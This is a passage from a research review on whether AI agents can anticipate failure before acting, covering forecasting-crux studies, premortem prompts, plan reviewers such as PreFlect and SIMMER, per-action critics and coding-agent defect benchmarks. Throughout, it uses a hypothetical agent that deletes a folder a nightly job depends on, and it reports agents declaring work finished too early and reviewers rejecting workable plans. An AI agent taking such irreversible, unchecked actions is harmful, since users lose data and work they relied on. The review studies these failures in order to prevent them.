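Comparing many attempts takes the most computation, and Reber and colleagues used its results as the standard for the other two methods. Asking the model in advance is the closest to a premortem, since an agent needs to know what to check before it acts.

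The forecasts covered 59 games in the 2026 US college basketball tournament and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. One set of Metaculus forecasts was about whether the airline Frontier would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. For each game, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote nine forecasts from scouting reports on the two teams and named the cruxes in advance. For each Metaculus event, GPT-5 nano wrote about 30 forecasts, each with its own web searches, and the larger GPT-5.4 named the cruxes.

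### Matching paraphrases

Two lists of cruxes rarely use the same words, so Reber and colleagues drew 25 cruxes from each list and had a program group the 50 by meaning. In the main analysis, two cruxes counted as the same if settling one would necessarily settle the other. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists, which is the previous section's measure applied to groups of paraphrases instead of single reasons.

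That share depends heavily on the size of the groups, because a crux that matches nothing else forms a group of one, which can't contain both lists. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels that showed which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of c cruxes ends up with both labels with probability

1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The probability is zero for a group of one, 51 percent for a group of two and 95 percent for a group of five. Averaging over all the groups gives the baseline for that game or event.

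| | Overlap with the cruxes from many attempts | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, asked in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus, asked in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Basketball, one attempt | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, one attempt | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes named in advance fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Reading a single attempt came much closer. (For those two rows, the researchers first removed any crux that came from comparing that attempt with another. Doing the same for the cruxes named in advance left them 27 and 22 points below their baselines.)

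The paper concludes that models asked in advance "do worse than a random shuffle". The shuffle redistributes the cruxes that both methods have already found, to show how much the two lists would overlap if they came from the same pool. An overlap far below that means the model asked in advance wrote about recognisably different questions, not that random guesses would have found more of the right ones.

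For Iowa State's game against Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive. This had some basis, since one scouting report ranked Iowa State 340th in the country at free throws, though it sounds like a question that would fit any basketball game. The free-throw question didn't match the disagreements in the sample. One question that did divide the forecasts was about turnovers, and one forecast relied on Iowa State having forced 23 of them against Arizona State on March 7.

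### Asking for more detail

Reber and colleagues tested whether the cruxes named in advance missed because they were vague, and found that more specific ones overlapped no more with the cruxes from many attempts. In the basketball games, only 32 percent of the original cruxes named in advance stated a value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 91 percent of those from many attempts. When the model was told to be that specific, 97 percent of its new cruxes stated a value, but the overlap stayed at about 17 percent, the same as when the original prompt was rerun that day. The gap below the baseline shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the baseline fell.

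Adding "be specific" to the prompt may therefore not fix a generic premortem. The model can add detail without getting better at identifying what matters. For example, the disk-cleaning agent could replace "somebody might need the files" with a story about a billing job that doesn't exist.

The gap also appeared with three open-weight models. When models predicted one another's cruxes, they did only about a point better on their own forecasts than on another model's. An agent may therefore have little special insight into its own reasoning. If so, a developer could have a different model write the premortem and lose almost nothing.

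### The premortem among the prompts

For the Metaculus events, Reber and colleagues asked for cruxes in advance using eleven differently worded prompts, one of which was a premortem. In the premortem, they asked the model to imagine a time after the outcome was known, when "the consensus forecast turned out to be badly wrong", and to "work backwards". The model had to explain one scenario in which the consensus was too high and another in which it was too low, then turn the facts behind each error into cruxes.

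The paper doesn't report results for each prompt, so readers can't judge the premortem wording separately. The researchers sent each prompt five times per event and pooled the answers. If all the prompts produced about the same number of cruxes, only two or three of the 25 scored for each event came from the premortem. The researchers have released the models' outputs, so someone could score the premortem cruxes separately. But with 15 events, only a large difference between prompts would be detectable, because asking for the cruxes a second time moved the Metaculus gap by about ten points.

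None of the five basketball prompts was a premortem. The closest one told the model to argue against the consensus prediction by listing what would have to be true for the underdog to win and which of the favourite's strengths might fail. This is still a forward-looking question because it leaves open who wins.

### Disagreement is not the same as failure

The models had an obvious disadvantage on Metaculus, because the model asked in advance saw only the text of the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. Some forecasts of Frontier's bankruptcy cited the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and a risk score calculated from Frontier's accounts. GPT-5.4 could have named these only if it remembered them from training. A disk-cleaning agent that has never seen the schedule of jobs lacks information in the same way.

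This explanation mostly doesn't apply to the basketball games, because the model asked in advance read every scouting report that the forecasts used. Still, it read all six reports at once, whereas each forecast used only one per team. The reports sometimes conflicted. For example, one gave Iowa State's record as 27 wins and 7 losses, and another gave it as 26 and 6. Some forecasts may therefore have disagreed only because they used different reports. That can't explain the Metaculus gap, where there were no such reports.

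The matching program is a weaker part of the study. The researchers chose its instructions by comparing its decisions with another model's verdicts on 2,000 pairs of basketball cruxes. That model found only 34 matches, and only three linked a crux named in advance with one from many attempts. The overlap depends on matches of this kind, and nobody knows how well the program recognises them. When a single model rewrote both lists in vaguer terms, the basketball gap fell from 26 to 15 points, so part of the gap may come from differences in style.

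The test's main limit for premortems is that it measures disagreement among a model's own forecasts, not the causes of failed actions. If an agent drafted its plan ten times and treated old_exports as clutter every time, comparing the drafts would not reveal the nightly job, because they would all contain the same mistake. A model could also do badly on this test and still be good at naming real causes of failure, because the overlap counts every crux equally, including those that would barely change the forecast.

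Comparing drafts might still help an agent when its drafts differ. If three of ten drafts move the folder to another disk and seven delete it, the agent can look for the factual assumption on which they differ and check it before doing either. For each basketball game, asking in advance cost about 1.2 cents and comparing all the pairs cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents, not counting the forecasts. Reber and colleagues leave open whether the method works for plans and code changes, which don't end in a number that can differ between two attempts.

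### Cruxes that move a market

A crux is more useful if learning the answer changes what people believe about the outcome. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where the price of a bet estimates the event's probability. The researchers gave eight models the same news articles on each question and asked for one crux that would be settled within a particular 30-day window. They then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux was settled with the average in the 24 hours after.

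If the price moved from p to p′, the crux scored

p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

bits of information, or zero if it was too vague to settle. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Choosing a random moment in the window would have scored 0.007, and choosing the best moment with hindsight 0.129. For a market that starts at 50 percent, those scores correspond to moves to about 57, 55 and 71 percent, respectively.

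Nearly all the models could write a question with a clear answer, but that shows little about whether the answer will matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the eight, wrote one 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4. But its score of 0.009 was not reliably better than random timing, whereas GPT-5.4's score of 0.013 was.

Small differences in a crux's wording could greatly change its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. Timing matters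 for an agent too, because a check that reveals the nightly job is of little use after the deletion.

Other news can also move a price, so a single score may depend heavily on luck. Dai and colleagues therefore compared models only by their average scores. They also gave the cruxes and their answers to three other models, which forecast the original events. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. These cruxes therefore carried information about the outcome as well as about traders' reactions.

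The scores rose with the models' general ability (a correlation of 0.90), and models stronger than any of the eight now exist, so today's models may well choose better cruxes. The best score here, though, was far below the hindsight figure.

### A premortem prompt tested on its own

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, reported a separate result for a premortem. They compared 37 prompts with a plain one that only asked for a probability. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

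The premortem prompt had the model imagine both results before giving its forecast. In the success scenario, "It's one year from now and the outcome has definitely occurred", and the model had to explain the chain of events that led there. In the failure scenario, the outcome had definitely not occurred, and the model had to explain what prevented it. Explaining both results should avoid some of the bias that comes from explaining only one, as it did for the students who explained two relationships between risk-taking and success in firefighters.

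Compared with the plain prompt, the premortem improved the Brier score by 0.008, which could easily be due to chance. The paper gives a p value of 0.774 after correcting for the number of prompts. The correction seems to have been applied twice, but applying it once gives about 0.40, which is still far from significant. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of 0.003. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so even an improvement of 0.019 would be modest.

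A simpler analysis, which did not account for some questions and models being harder to improve than others, found a gain of 0.013. The gain was significant before the correction (p = 0.019) but not after it (p = 0.089).

Other ways of making the model think did about as well:

| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis |
|---|---|
| How many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way? | −0.014 |
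| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Premortem | −0.008 |
| Update a probability with Bayes' rule | +0.030 |

Of the prompts in the table, only the Bayesian one had a statistically reliable effect in this analysis, and it made the forecasts worse. In the simpler analysis, the two prompts about similar cases also had reliable effects, and they improved the forecasts. That makes sense, because they direct the model to consider how often such events happen, which assuming a failure leaves out.

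In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and combined the premortem with an instruction to imagine different scenarios. The combination scored 0.004 worse than the plain prompt, a difference that could again be due to chance.

The premortem may not have been tested fairly. Some questions would be settled within a week, so a story set a year later didn't suit them. Others asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on one date than on another, and explaining a warm day in advance does little to help predict that. The researchers also scored only the final probability and didn't check whether a model that forecast poorly had still named the true cause in its failure scenario.

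### Failures predicted before they happen

No study from 2026 appears to have compared a model's prediction of why an action would fail with what went wrong when the action ran, though three come close.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a probe, a small program that reads a robot model's internal activity and predicts how the robot will fail. The paper compares the predicted types of failure with the real ones, and it measures the probe against a rule that always predicts the most common type. The equivalent rule for a premortem would be to answer "there was no backup" every time, and a premortem is worth running only if it does better than that.

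On the LIBERO-X tasks, the probe's first guess was better than the rule by up to 149 percent on familiar tasks and 79 percent on new ones. These are relative gains in a score that gives every type of failure equal weight. If there were ten types, the rule would score 10 percent and the probe up to about 25 percent on familiar tasks. On a real robot, the gain fell from 171 percent on familiar tasks to 8 percent on new ones. The probe doesn't put anything into words, so these results show that a model's internal activity can contain information about a coming failure, but not that the model could report it in a premortem.

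*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts about a whole model rather than a single action. The researchers registered predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking, revised them after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, and then compared them with data from its real use. They made the predictions by simulating the model's deployment, not by asking a model what would go wrong.

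*Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models working in a terminal, comes closest to testing a premortem before an action. Before each task, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to succeed. Afterwards, GPT-5 sorted a sample of the failed attempts into types, such as disobeying the instructions or declaring the work finished too early. If the researchers had also asked at the start, "If you fail, what will be the reason?", they could have calculated how often the model predicted the right type of failure.

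Even then, the types of failure would be too broad to guide an agent. "I declared the work finished too early" could explain failures on almost any task. To be useful, the answer would have to name the specific requirement the model was going to miss, early enough for the model to meet it.

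## Experiments in which agents are prompted to anticipate failure before acting

An agent has to act on its own warning, unlike a model asked only for a forecast. Since 2024, several research teams have had agents look for possible problems before acting and measured whether the agents then perform better. Some checks cover one action at a time and others a whole plan. The results conflict, partly because the teams define failure differently.

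### An alternative for every action

The simplest check asks for a second choice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Devil's Advocate*, built an agent from GPT-4 for WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. It works as follows:

1. The model splits the task into subtasks and proposes the next action.
2. Before the agent acts, the model gets a follow-up to complete: "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:".
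3. The program stores the alternatives in a stack, puts the original action on top, and carries out the original.
4. The model judges whether the resulting page suits the subtask. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to the earlier page and tries the next alternative.
5. If the alternatives run out before the task is done, the model writes a new plan.

In one task, a user wants to know the colour of a picture frame bought in a month with two orders. The agent opens one order, finds no frame, and goes back to open the other.

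The prompt doesn't require the agent to consider why its first action might be wrong, so the agent lists only remedies. The prompt also doesn't stop the agent from taking that action. This suits browsing, where opening the wrong order does no harm, but going back to an earlier web page doesn't cancel a purchase. In the disk-space example, the agent would delete old_exports with "move the folder to another disk" as its backup plan, and after the deletion there would be no folder to move.

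After seven rounds of attempts, the agent had completed 23.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 22.7 percent for a tree-search agent and 19.8 percent for an agent that planned, acted and revised its plan after failing. The tree-search agent is the more useful comparison because it also kept several candidate actions, but got them by sampling the model repeatedly. The follow-up question therefore added 0.8 percentage points, or six or seven tasks, but it reduced the average number of plan revisions per task from 1.16 to 0.64.

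*PreAct* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had agents predict what they would observe after each action, then compare the prediction with what they saw. This raised GPT-4's success rate on household tasks from 68 to 78 percent.

### Checking a plan for known mistakes

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, moved the check from the action to the plan, and based it on mistakes that agents had already made. They ran a basic agent three times on each of 100 practice questions and kept the 32 questions that it answered correctly in some runs but not in others. A model compared the good and bad runs and wrote 68 diagnoses of what had gone wrong in the planning. After merging and pruning, three types of error remained:

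- Insufficient constraint verification: the plan accepts an answer without checking it against every condition in the question.
- Shallow content verification: the plan relies on search snippets or summaries without reading the pages properly.
- Ineffective tool selection: the plan keeps using a tool that has already failed or can't do the job.

When the agent writes a plan for a new task, a separate reviewer running on the same model examines it before the agent acts. The reviewer sees the task, the plan, the available tools, a summary of earlier actions, and the three types of error with examples. It must either pass the plan or fail it, and if it fails the plan, it must name the type of error, quote direct evidence, and explain how the error would affect the task. It may flag at most two errors, and only ones that would cause failure. The reviewer then rewrites the plan, guided by examples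 of runs that avoided the same mistake. If the agent later gets stuck, it can ask for a new plan, which goes through the same review.

The taxonomy and the two-error limit both discourage generic lists. The taxonomy replaces the open question of what could go wrong with three mistakes that this kind of agent has made, which excludes risks such as power cuts or a general lack of time. The limit means the reviewer has to rank errors and report no more than two. It can also report none, so it has no need to pad the list.

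Even so, Wang, Cao and colleagues kept the three types generic so that they would apply in any field. They removed a fourth type, about poor search queries, because it was too specific to single actions. A criticism like "the plan doesn't check every condition" would fit most plans, much as "there was no backup" fits most deletions. With GPT-4.1, the reviewer failed 74 percent of the plans it checked, and two of the three types made up 98 percent of the errors it reported.

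A reviewer that assigns a generic failure type can still give a specific reason for it. In one task, the agent had to explain a symbol in the banner of a website that no longer existed. After 14 fruitless steps, it planned to retrieve archived pictures of the site. The reviewer classed this as ineffective tool selection, because the page-reading tool couldn't retrieve images, and changed the plan to reading the archived page's source code. The agent found the answer within three more steps. However, much of the evidence for the reviewer's objection came from the agent's earlier failures.

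A complaint about unverified constraints might help the disk-cleaning agent by prompting it to check whether anything uses the folder. But PreFlect's reviewer reads a summary of earlier actions instead of the full record, and a summary of thirty steps could easily leave out the one line about the nightly job.

### What the PreFlect ablations show

The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web research and other tool use. With PreFlect's review and option to re-plan, an agent using GPT-4.1 solved 58.2 percent of the tasks, up from 46.1 percent, and one using Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 59.4 percent, up from 50.3 percent. Two established methods of self-criticism reached at most 49.7 percent with GPT-4.1 and 52.7 percent with Gemini. On 100 short factual questions, PreFlect raised correct answers from 72 to 83 with GPT-4.1 and from 76 to 81 with Gemini. One of the established methods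 also reached 81 with Gemini.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, used GPT-4.1:

| Version | GAIA tasks solved, out of 165 |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 76 |
| Review without the taxonomy, plus re-planning | 83 |
| Review with the taxonomy, no re-planning | 85 |
| Full PreFlect | 96 |

The taxonomy seems to matter, since replacing it with an open-ended request to find critical errors cut the gain over the plain agent from 20 tasks to seven, even with re-planning. If each version ran only once, a gain of seven tasks could be due to chance.

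No version had re-planning without review, so the ablations can't show how much the review adds to an agent that is free to change its plan. No version changed the limit of two errors either, so the experiment doesn't show that the limit helped, though it is a sensible precaution.

The reviewer failed 74 percent of plans, and some of these failures may also have been false alarms, since the plain agent failed only 54 percent of the tasks. If each task had only one plan, the reviewer would have rejected at least 20 workable plans in every 100 it reviewed. The real figure may differ, because the agent wrote several plans per task and probably more for the hard ones. A false alarm here leads only to a rewritten plan, which is usually much less harmful than interrupting the user needlessly.

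### One review or a check at every step

A GAIA answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show what kind of failure a review prevents. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, distinguished the kinds by having six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks. A program then ran each plan in a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects, and recorded three kinds of failure:

- Immediate failures block an action at once, as when the agent tries to pick up an egg while already holding a bowl.
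- Latent failures produce no error while the plan runs, as when the agent leaves the stove on.
- Irreversible failures are latent failures that no later step can repair, as when the agent cuts salad on a board contaminated by raw chicken.

Deleting old_exports would cause a latent failure, because the command would succeed but the nightly job would fail hours later. Without a backup, the failure would also be irreversible.

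Lu and colleagues compared two ways of catching such failures. In the single review, the model writes a complete plan, rereads it with a checklist of common errors and hazards, and writes a corrected version. In step-by-step foresight, the model is prompted to simulate each step before committing to it, considering what the agent is holding, whether the action is possible, what it would change and whether it would create a hygiene hazard. It also has to check that everything is in a safe state at the end. With either method, the model gets no feedback from the kitchen while it writes.

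These are the numbers of plans, out of 100, with at least one failure of each kind:

| Model and method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, plan only | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4, single review | 63 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4, step-by-step foresight | 38 | 17 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, plan only | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single review | 47 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, step-by-step foresight | 35 | 20 | 16 |

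Foresight prevented many more immediate failures than the single review did. The review did slightly better on latent failures, and the two methods tied on irreversible ones. Foresight's results look a little better when measured by failures per plan instead of the number of affected plans. GPT-5.4's latent failures fell from 1.11 per plan to 0.40 with the review and 0.34 with foresight. For Claude Opus 4.6, the review stayed slightly ahead, with 0.26 latent failures per plan against 0.30 for foresight.

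Some of the benefit of foresight may come from extra thinking. GPT-5.4 wrote its plain plans at low reasoning effort and its foresight plans at high effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only for foresight. The other four models used the same settings for both kinds of plan, and DeepSeek V3.2 improved the most of these. Its immediate failures fell from 4.88 to 1.66 per plan, but latent failures fell only from 1.66 to 1.23 and irreversible failures from 1.46 to 1.14. For the weaker Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3.5, 99 of the 100 plans still contained an immediate failure.

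Lu and colleagues also tested the parts of the foresight prompt separately on GPT-5.4:

| Part of the prompt | Immediate failures per plan | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Keeping track of the kitchen's state | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Safety checks | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Keeping track of the state did not reduce latent failures. The safety checks halved them, but the prompt for those checks names the hazards being scored. It mentions unwashed fruit, a shared cutting board and uncooked eggs, and the scoring program looks for unwashed food, contamination and uncooked ingredients. The checklist for the single review gives the model just as much help. Even without review, showing GPT-5.4 a few examples of latent failures cut its total failures from 2.86 to 1.70 per plan.

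The experiment is therefore better evidence that a good checklist helps than that imagining failure does. Generic reasons for failure work well in a kitchen because the same few hazards recur, but no checklist written in advance would include the nightly job.

SIMMER also gives a good reason to think before acting. When GPT-5.4 acted step by step and saw the kitchen's response after each step, its immediate failures almost disappeared (0.06 per plan), but its latent failures rose to 1.98. Latent failures produce no error message for the agent to learn from.

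### A critic that reads the same history

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. The study used 50 planning tasks described in ordinary language, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. Each task had a formal model, a set of exact rules for what every action requires and changes. An agent could call one set of tools to inspect the situation and another to change it. A single impossible action ended the run.

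In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it. This critic read the same history as the agent but couldn't inspect anything itself. It judged whether the action was safe and valid, then approved or rejected it with a reason.

The critic didn't raise success for any of the four models. GPT-4o completed 40 percent of the solvable tasks without it and 35 percent with it, and GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 7.5 percent to zero. Impossible actions ended 67 percent of runs without the critic and 66 percent with it. The share of runs that ran out of tool calls rose from 0.6 to 15 percent, because every rejection used up a call.

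The agents also rarely inspected the current state before acting. Their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3 percent of actions. In 58 percent of the runs that included an action, the agent never inspected the state. Adding the critic hardly changed the rate of inspection before actions, which was 6.7 percent with the critic and 6.4 percent without it. This is a problem for premortems, because an imagined cause of failure is useful mainly for deciding what to check.

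Inspecting more often might not have been enough. The same models did better when they wrote the whole plan at once, without being able to inspect anything. GPT-4o's best result this way was 77.5 percent, nearly twice its best as an agent. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

The paper concludes that the most expensive strategies raised costs by up to 20 to 30 times without improving average success. The largest measured increase was for Tree of Thoughts, which used about 22 times as many tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. In this method, the model proposes several continuations of a plan, scores them and keeps the best two. Tree of Thoughts lowered success for three of the four models compared with asking directly for a plan. But it doesn't prompt the model to consider what could go wrong, so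 this result is stronger evidence against expensive deliberation in general than against anticipating failure.

### Why the results conflict

The three 2026 experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | PreFlect | SIMMER | Formal test, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Web research | Cooking plans | Planning problems with exact rules |
| Models | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and four others | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each |
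| What the check adds | Mistakes from earlier runs | State tracking and named hazards | A second reading of the same history |
| After a mistake | The agent can try something else | The plan continues | The run ends |
| Measure | Correct final answers | Failures in the plan | Tasks completed without an impossible action |

The results conflict most clearly on impossible actions. Foresight removed 73 percent of them for GPT-5.4 and 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while the critic removed almost none. Differences between the models explain part of this gap. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose models without built-in reasoning, and SIMMER's weaker models also gained little from checking their plans.

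The content of the check probably matters too. The foresight prompt makes the model work out what the agent is holding and which containers are open, whereas the critic is asked a general question about whether the move is safe and valid. PreFlect's ablation also suggests this, since the review helped much less without its list of known mistakes. A model that has overlooked a fact once may well overlook it again if the second prompt adds nothing to the first.

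The measure could also miss a small benefit. If a task takes ten actions and each has a 10 percent chance of being impossible, about 35 percent of runs succeed. A critic that caught one in ten of these mistakes would raise that to only 39 percent, a change too small to detect reliably with 40 solvable tasks. After correction for multiple comparisons, a difference between agents had to reach 22.5 points to be significant, so the test could have missed even a gain as large as PreFlect's. But the critic's results were level or worse for all four models, so they don't suggest a hidden benefit.

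### Defects that the task does not mention

A test from November 2026 uses newer models and more closely resembles the nightly job. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes to open-source programs. In each pair, the first change introduced a defect that the second repaired, typically about three months later. The agent gets only the first task, and hidden tests then check whether its code contains the same defect.

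One such defect was in Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. A contributor changed how it recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds one project's software. The new code looked for a standard marker file, but environments made with the popular tool conda don't have one. The problem was discovered 23 days later.

On average, the eleven models completed the original task 60.7 percent of the time, but completed it and avoided the later defect only 14.8 percent of the time. When the researchers described the defect to them, the average success rate was 91.2 percent. The agents were mostly able to prevent the defect but didn't recognise that they needed to, which is the kind of failure a premortem is supposed to prevent.

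Prompting agents to be proactive helped somewhat, raising the combined success rate by 11.3 points for Claude Opus 5, but it often reduced success on the original task. Popular code-review skills, which are ready-made instructions like the premortem skills described earlier, brought no improvement.

This measure is useful because the agent has to deal with a defect that really occurred and gets no credit for a long or plausible list of risks. However, an agent can also avoid the defect by luck if it writes the code differently from the original programmer. And because every original change was faulty, the test can't measure how often the agent raises false alarms about sound changes.

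Pausing alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve an agent's success rate. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) inserted one of two prompts before an agent's first edit to a faulty program, neither of which asked about failure. The first told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its strategy for fixing it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate stayed at about 65 percent, and GPT-5's rose only from 44.4 to 46.0 percent. The second told GPT-5 to write a test that exposes the bug, and its success rate stayed at 44 percent.

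When GPT-5 failed a task, it tended to make much the same wrong fix across its five attempts. When it stated its understanding, it may therefore have only written out the same misreading. A premortem could do better if it makes the model consider that its understanding may be wrong, but nobody has shown that it does.

Mehta also gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents still edited the correct code in 60 to 90 percent of runs. An agent this inclined to act may well write a sensible warning and then ignore it.

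Warnings sometimes change an agent's actions. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a separate model to advise an agent before each step. Warnings of failure made up 77 percent of the advice that changed the agent's next action and 29 percent of the advice that didn't. But success rates were lowest for the versions whose advice changed actions most often, so changing an action doesn't necessarily improve it.

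### What deliberation costs

The experiments measured cost in different units, so only the ratios are comparable, and those only roughly:

| Added step | Compared with | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| PreFlect's review and re-planning | The same agent without them | 18% more money |
| Writing a failing test first (GPT-5) | The same agent without the prompt | 64% more steps |
| Critic before each action | The same agent without a critic | 1.8 times the tokens |
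| Up to three rounds of critique and revision | Asking directly for a plan | About 5 times the tokens |
| Tree of Thoughts | Asking directly for a plan | About 22 times the tokens |

PreFlect's extra cost was small in absolute terms. It raised the cost of the GAIA run from $46.31 to $54.48, an increase of about five cents per task. Since the agent solved 20 more tasks, each additional correct answer cost about 41 cents. As the condition given earlier shows, whether a premortem is worthwhile depends on the loss it prevents, and most losses that would justify one are much larger than five cents. The time a user wastes on a false alarm can easily matter more than this added expense.

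Reviewing every action beforehand nearly doubles the work if the critic reads the agent's whole history, as the agent itself normally does at each step. This fits the measured factor of 1.8. If a fixed rule instead selected only the 0.8 percent of tool calls that Anthropic found to be apparently irreversible, and each review used about as many tokens as an ordinary step, total token use would rise by less than 1 percent. The extra token use is therefore a good reason not to review every action, but a weak reason not to review the few that the agent can't undo.

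### The missing comparison of wordings

None of these prompts is a premortem in the strict sense:

| Method | What the prompt asks, in short | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | If this action is wrong, what should the next one be? | Conditional, and asks for no reason |
| PreAct | What will you observe after this action? | Forward question, not limited to failure |
| PreFlect | Which critical errors could make this plan fail? | Forward question |
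| SIMMER, single review | Does the plan contain any of these errors? | Forward question |
| SIMMER, foresight | What would happen if you took this step? | Forward question |
| Critic | Is this action safe and valid? | Forward question |

Devil's Advocate comes closest to asking the model to assume failure, but the word "if" in its prompt leaves open whether the action is wrong. The other prompts let the model answer that nothing is wrong, and PreFlect and the critic include an explicit verdict for that answer. The positive results therefore support asking what might go wrong, especially with detailed questions, but they don't show whether stating the failure as a fact would work better.

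No published experiment appears to vary only whether an agent is prompted to anticipate failure before it acts. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes the nearest comparison, in which models estimated whether a coding agent had succeeded. After the work was finished, one prompt asked only for an estimate, and another first told the model that its job was to find problems. Each model's score shows how well its estimates separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The instruction to find problems raised Claude's score from 0.55 to 0.64 but lowered GPT's from 0.58 to 0.55. The uncertainty around each score was more than 0.1 in either direction, so neither change is reliable. The prompt also didn't state that the work had failed, and it came too late to prevent a failure.

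A trial that settled the question could use two prompts that differ by one word:

- "You are about to delete old_exports. This *may* turn out to be a mistake. Give up to two reasons why."
- "You are about to delete old_exports. This *will* turn out to be a mistake. Give up to two reasons why."

Both prompts look ahead, so any difference in results would come from how certain they make failure sound. The backward-looking versions described earlier could separately test the effect of tense. A third group of runs should get a neutral request of similar length, such as describing what the command will do, and a fourth should get no extra prompt. All the runs need the same model, reasoning effort and permission to inspect files.

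Such a trial is easier to run with agents than with people. A researcher can save the agent's context and a copy of the server just before the deletion, then continue from that point with each prompt, and the agent won't remember the other runs.

Each harmful action should have a harmless counterpart that differs in a single fact. For example, the nightly job reads from old_exports in one copy of the server and is switched off in the other. An agent can tell the copies apart only by finding out whether the job is on.

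The researchers should record whether the agent names the job, checks the schedule, and changes its command, and what state the server is in the next morning. If one wording fails, these records would show at which step. An agent that names the job but never checks the schedule needs a different remedy from one that never thinks of the job.

The trial would need to be larger than most of those above. Suppose that on 20 percent of harmful actions only the assumed-failure prompt leads the agent to name the true cause, and on 10 percent only the forward question does. Detecting that difference with 80 percent probability would take about 230 harmful actions, plus their harmless counterparts.

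The sound twins matter as much as the harmful actions. Suppose the forward question stops 50 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of sound ones, while assumed failure stops 60 percent and 15 percent. A trial with only harmful actions would favour assumed failure. But if one action in a hundred is harmful, switching to assumed failure would stop one more harmful action and 99 more sound ones in every thousand actions.

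## Experiments in training models to anticipate failure

The agents in the previous section anticipated failure because a prompt told them to. Researchers can also train a model to do this, rewarding it either for naming the right risk or only for a good final result. The model needs examples of foresight to learn from. One research team had a stronger model imagine what might go wrong, while another collected runs in which an agent failed.

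### Harms written down before the answer

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, call their method "premortem reasoning". Before answering a request, the model lists harms that an answer could cause (H), analyses their consequences (A) and writes constraints that the answer must respect (M). A model normally draws its answer y to a request x from a single distribution, p(y | x). InvThink splits this into two steps:

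z ~ p(z | x), where z = (H, A, M)

y ~ p(y | x, z)

The answer now depends on both the request and the written harms, though the model may not use the harms well.

A developer can get this behaviour from a prompt alone. The trained version starts with a teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote harms, consequences and constraints for a safety dataset with about 30,000 training conversations. It listed 2.4 harms per request on average. A smaller model then learned to imitate these examples by minimising the average of

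−log p(z, y | x) = −log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z)

The right-hand side shows that this loss penalises the model for departing from the teacher's harms, not only from the example answers.

Reinforcement learning follows, on a fifth of the data. The model writes four complete outputs for each request, and an automated moderation service scores them:

r = 1 − (the highest risk score that the answer receives in any category)

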